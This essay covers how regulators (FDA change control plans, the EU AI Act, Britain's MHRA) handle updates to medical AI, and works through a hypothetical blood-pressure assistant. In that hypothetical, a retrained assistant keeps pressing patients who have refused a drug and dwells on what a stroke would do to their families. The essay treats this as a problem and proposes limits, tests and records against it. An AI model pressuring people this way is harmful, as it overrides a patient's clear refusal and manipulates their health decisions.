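A company can combine these methods. On the day a medical body replaces a recommendation, the company could put the new one in the system prompt, then include it in the next round of training. Once tests show that the new model follows the new recommendation without the added text, the company should remove that text. Otherwise, when the recommendation next changes, the old instruction could make an up-to-date model give outdated advice.

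## Who approves updates to medical AI

A company that runs an ordinary chatbot can add a rule to the system prompt or release a retrained model without outside approval. The maker of a medical device often can't, because the regulator authorised the version that the company tested. That version may become outdated, but changing it may need a new authorisation.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450. Most went through the 510(k) pathway for moderate-risk devices, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device with no such predecessor can use the De Novo pathway, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. After 510(k)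 clearance, a company must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If each application took six months, a company that wanted to recalibrate its model every quarter could not keep to that schedule.

### Asking for permission in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a company ask once for permission to make several later changes. If it follows the authorised plan, it does not need a new application for each change. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020. Congress did not provide for them in statute until December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

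The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts such a plan should contain. The current version, issued in August 2025, keeps all three. The document is guidance, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

The description of modifications lists each change the company intends to make. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the company can test. For each one, the company states whether people or software will carry it out, whether every hospital will get the same update, and roughly how often updates will happen. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more kinds of camera, and improving results for a group of patients on whom the company had too little data. The changes must not alter the device's intended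 use.

The modification protocol describes the data, retraining and evaluation for each change, and how the company will release the update and inform users. The company sets the pass mark in advance. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a hospital monitor warns staff when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. To pass, the new version must significantly reduce false alarms, and the share of unstable patients it detects must stay within a set margin of the original device's figure. Comparing each version with the original keeps small declines from adding up. If the monitor first detected 90% of unstable patients and the margin were two percentage points, comparing each version only with the previous one could let the detection rate fall to 80% after five updates.

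In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how it will limit the risks. If the monitor gave fewer false alarms, nurses would be more likely to take its alarms seriously, but a monitor that sounds less often might miss patients who need help. The company should identify that risk in the assessment and show which test in the protocol would detect it.

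The FDA's examples show where a plan's permission ends.

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for primary care | Use on phones that meet the plan's camera specifications | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
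| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court. Changing the plan itself usually requires another application, so a plan helps only with changes the company foresaw.

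The ventilator example is the most important one for norms. The maker planned the change and retrained the model, but had to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so the permission no longer applied. When a norm is outdated, the standard has changed by definition. A plan can therefore cover the update only if it refers to whichever edition of a guideline is current and says what the company will do when a new edition appears.

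### European and British rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 classes an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The maker needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the device's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker specified in advance in its technical documents do not count as substantial. This provision resembles the American plan, but is part of a general law on AI.

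The Act also requires the maker to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written monitoring plan. Device makers can combine this with the monitoring that EU device law already requires. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. On either timetable, the rules did not yet apply in December 2026, and device makers were still working under the older device law.

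Britain regulates medical AI mainly through its general law on medical devices. In 2023 its regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing principles for change control plans. Under these principles, a plan should be narrow, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users, and designed for the whole life of the device. The principles are not law, but since June 2025 device makers in Great Britain have had stricter legal duties to monitor products already on sale. The MHRA also runs a programme called the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work together on the problems of new products. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026.

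In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) observes that Britain, the EU and the United States all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. Harvey thinks this could benefit both patients and developers, but only if someone enforces the monitoring and pays for it.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

This system is hard to apply to language models because nobody can test every question a patient might ask. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and doesn't change policy. The FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

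The paper ranks risk on two scales. One measures how independently the software acts, from giving information, to telling someone what to do, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm a wrong answer could cause. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA ranks advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low and advice on adjusting insulin high, although both are only text.

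The FDA is considering an approach to pre-release testing modelled on how doctors qualify. A device would take standard tests of its knowledge and safety, then undergo checks in more realistic settings, such as running unseen alongside normal care. One proposed test would treat false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure, which is the paper's most direct treatment of outdated medical advice.

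According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of controls for later changes to these devices, from a note in the company's own records to FDA authorisation before release. Change control plans are one option. The FDA also asks how a device maker should detect changes to a language model that another company supplies. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, and device makers could refer to it in their applications.

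The most disputed question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain authorisation, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release tests one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics would gain from more applications, but its argument is consistent with the evidence from risk models that no validation is final.

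Lenz (2026), a specialist in device regulation, is more sceptical in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Monitoring could also take years to reveal an assistant's poor advice on preventing heart attacks, because most of the heart attacks would happen long after the advice was given.

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the paper, with widely varying advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It warns that if a small difference in classification brings much heavier requirements, companies will design products to stay just below the threshold. It also opposes treating a tool as riskier simply because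 patients use it. In its view, a tool that prepares someone for a doctor's appointment is very different from one that tells them to change their medicine today.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients and healthcare providers also commented. Earlier release is attractive for patients who can't easily see a doctor, but patients are also harmed if monitoring finds a fault late. More monitoring after release could mean more work for hospitals, and radiologists interviewed in 2024 already lacked the staff and money to monitor the AI they had. The FDA has asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies. The answer will largely determine whether patients are better off with earlier release in exchange for more monitoring.

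Firm rules are probably some way off. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year ending September 2027 include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives, which has been a draft since January 2025. Covington points out that the FDA took years to move from its 2019 discussion paper to its main guidance on AI devices, and that individual authorisations set the policy in the meantime.

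### Watching devices in hospitals

In November 2026 Marcus Schabacker, the head of the nonprofit ECRI, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday use. The project would track performance across hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for American hospitals to take part, but that Schabacker gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals. ECRI also now accepts reports of individual incidents involving AI through its network for reporting problems with medical devices, and has begun to receive them.

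Schabacker doubts that human review gives much protection by itself, since a clinician who glances at an X-ray may not catch the AI's mistake. Before they install a device, hospitals should decide who has the authority to intervene, including who can overrule the device in a particular case, suspend it for a whole unit, and decide when it is safe to use again.

Some hospitals also build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb thinks the government should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, and that three experts who spoke to RAPS agreed. A hospital that builds a model can see its own patients' results and correct the model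 quickly. That is a good reason for lighter rules on recalibration but a weaker one for lighter rules on values, because seeing the results doesn't give a hospital more authority over what its patients should accept.

### An assistant after the threshold falls

A hypothetical company sells an assistant that talks to people with mildly raised blood pressure. It estimates their ten-year cardiovascular risk and recommends lifestyle changes, either alone or with a drug. The FDA authorised it before the American guideline lowered its threshold for drug treatment from 10% to 7.5%, so the assistant still recommends only exercise and less salt to a man with a risk of 8.4%.

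Without a change control plan, the company would probably need to submit a new application, because the update affects who takes a drug. If 150 of every 1,000 users have a risk between 7.5% and 10%, the update would change the recommendation for all 150.

With a plan, the result depends on how the company worded it. If the plan named the old edition of the guideline as its reference standard, the company would be in the same position as the ventilator maker. A more useful plan might contain these terms:

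- **Trigger.** The medical society named in the plan publishes a new risk threshold for starting a drug.
- **Limits.** The new threshold is between 5% and 15%, and applies to the same kinds of patients and drugs.
- **Test.** The company runs the updated assistant on 1,000 stored cases. The new threshold should change the recommendation in 400 of them and leave it alone in the other 600.
- **Pass mark.** The assistant gives the new recommendation in at least 390 of the 400 cases, and none of the other 600 recommendations changes.
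- **Failure.** The company keeps the old version, warns users and their doctors that its threshold is out of date, and tells the FDA.

If none of the 600 recommendations changes, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of unwanted changes is below about 0.5% (3/600), as long as the stored cases resemble its users. The impact assessment would compare the heart attacks and strokes the drug should prevent with its side effects in people at lower risk.

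The FDA might not accept such a plan, because it would be approving a recommendation that nobody had yet written. The limits make this more reasonable, since the FDA could consider in advance the effects of any threshold from 5% to 15%. The plan should also require that the decision go back to the FDA if official bodies disagree, as they did over childhood vaccines.

The assistant's design affects how easy the change is to test. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. (The Congressional Research Service reports that the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, but it may have written before that clearance or classified the product differently.) In a device like this, the company can change the threshold by editing one number in the protocol, without touching the language model.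 If the model learned the threshold in training, teaching it a new one could also change how it talks to patients.

### When the update makes the assistant more insistent

Suppose the company does retrain the language model, and the man with an 8.4% risk says he doesn't want to take a daily pill. The old version would have explained the benefit, asked about his worries and accepted his answer. The new version raises the subject again in every conversation and dwells on what a stroke would do to his family.

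The new version works in the sense that 35 of every 100 reluctant patients start the drug, up from 20 with the old one. If the drug cuts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke by a quarter, from 8.4% to 6.3%, it prevents one for about every 48 people who take it (1/0.021). The other 47 take a daily drug without that benefit, and nobody can tell in advance who they will be.

Some doctors would think the extra pressure worthwhile, and others would think a clear refusal should end the matter. The guideline doesn't settle this, because it gives a threshold for recommending the drug but doesn't specify how many times to repeat the recommendation. Later health records would show how many strokes the new version prevented, but not how to weigh that benefit against a patient's wish to be left alone.

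Under a plan that measured success by blood pressure, the new version would be approved as an improvement. A later update that made the assistant accept refusals sooner would be rejected, because fewer patients would then take the drug. After several updates, the assistant could become very insistent without anyone having decided that it should.

The proposals in the FDA's discussion paper would catch part of this. According to Innolitics, the proposed tests would check for coercive language, among other things. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA is also considering how to treat long conversations that gradually turn into instructions. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as mere information. On the FDA's scales, the insistent assistant has moved towards directing action, so its risk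 is higher even though its medical knowledge is the same. The tests could show that the new version is more insistent, but someone would still have to decide how much pressure is acceptable.

The EU AI Act gives an assessor a more direct reason to ask, because it requires makers of high-risk systems to consider risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. But the Act doesn't specify how often an assistant may repeat its advice.

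A plan written for performance changes can therefore protect a value, but it is poorly suited to changing one. The company could include a limit in the plan, such as a rule that once a patient clearly refuses the drug, the assistant doesn't mention it again unless the patient asks or their risk rises. It would test every update on simulated conversations with reluctant patients and compare the results with those of the version that the FDA originally authorised. An update that broke the limit would need a new application, even if it improved patients' blood pressure. A deliberate change to the limit would also need one, because the company would have no outcome to use as a pass mark.

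The company might object that waiting for the FDA is too slow if patients complain that the assistant is bullying them. For urgent cases, the plan can let the company return at once to any version the FDA has already authorised. A new, gentler version would still have to wait, which is reasonable because an assistant that gives up too easily could also harm someone whose blood pressure is dangerously high.

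### Who should decide

The medical society is the natural body to set the threshold, because it already weighs the drug's benefits against its harms. How hard the assistant should press a patient is a separate decision, and the company should not make it alone, particularly if an insurer pays the company for every patient whose blood pressure comes under control. The FDA's expertise is in safety and effectiveness, so it is better placed to check that the assistant stays within a limit than to choose the limit.

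A panel of patients and clinicians could propose the limit, and its members should include people who have refused such drugs. The FDA would then review the limit as part of the application, and the device's public summary would state it in plain words. Each patient could also choose whether to receive reminders, which would remove much of the disagreement, since some people want nagging and others want to be left alone. The panel would still have to choose the default, which matters because many people never change it.

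The language model supplier's own specification also affects how its models try to persuade people, and no medical regulator approves it. The FDA would evaluate the finished assistant, not the underlying model. If the supplier replaced the model, the assistant might become more insistent even though the device maker hadn't chosen that change. Fixed model versions prevent silent changes, but the device maker still has to switch models when the supplier retires the old one. The device maker should repeat the tests with reluctant patients at each switch, and its contract should require the supplier to give early notice.

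### Records and reversal

The FDA already recommends that a device's labelling describe the changes made under a plan, the data behind them and the device's current performance. For a change that affects norms, the record should also include:

- the old and new norm, each in a sentence that a patient could understand;
- the reference standard, with its edition and date;
- who proposed the change, who approved it, and any objections;
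- examples of conversations in which the assistant's answer changed, including some with reluctant patients;
- the version of the language model and of the system prompt;
- the conditions under which the company will reverse the change, and who can order it.

Without such a record, a later auditor could see that the assistant had become more insistent but not whether anyone had intended it.

In its guidance, the FDA asks companies whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. For this assistant, restoring the whole earlier version would stop the pressure but also bring back the 10% threshold. The company should therefore keep the threshold and the conversational model separate, so it can reverse one without the other, and test the combination in advance. Hospitals that use the assistant also need someone with the authority to switch it off while the company investigates.

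Restoring an old version doesn't undo advice patients have already followed. The FDA also asks whether a company will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell those patients about important differences. After the threshold fell, this would mean contacting the 150 in every 1,000 users whose recommendation had changed. If the company withdrew the insistent version, it would have to find the patients who had started the drug under pressure, tell them what had happened, and offer them a new conversation with a doctor before they decided whether to continue.
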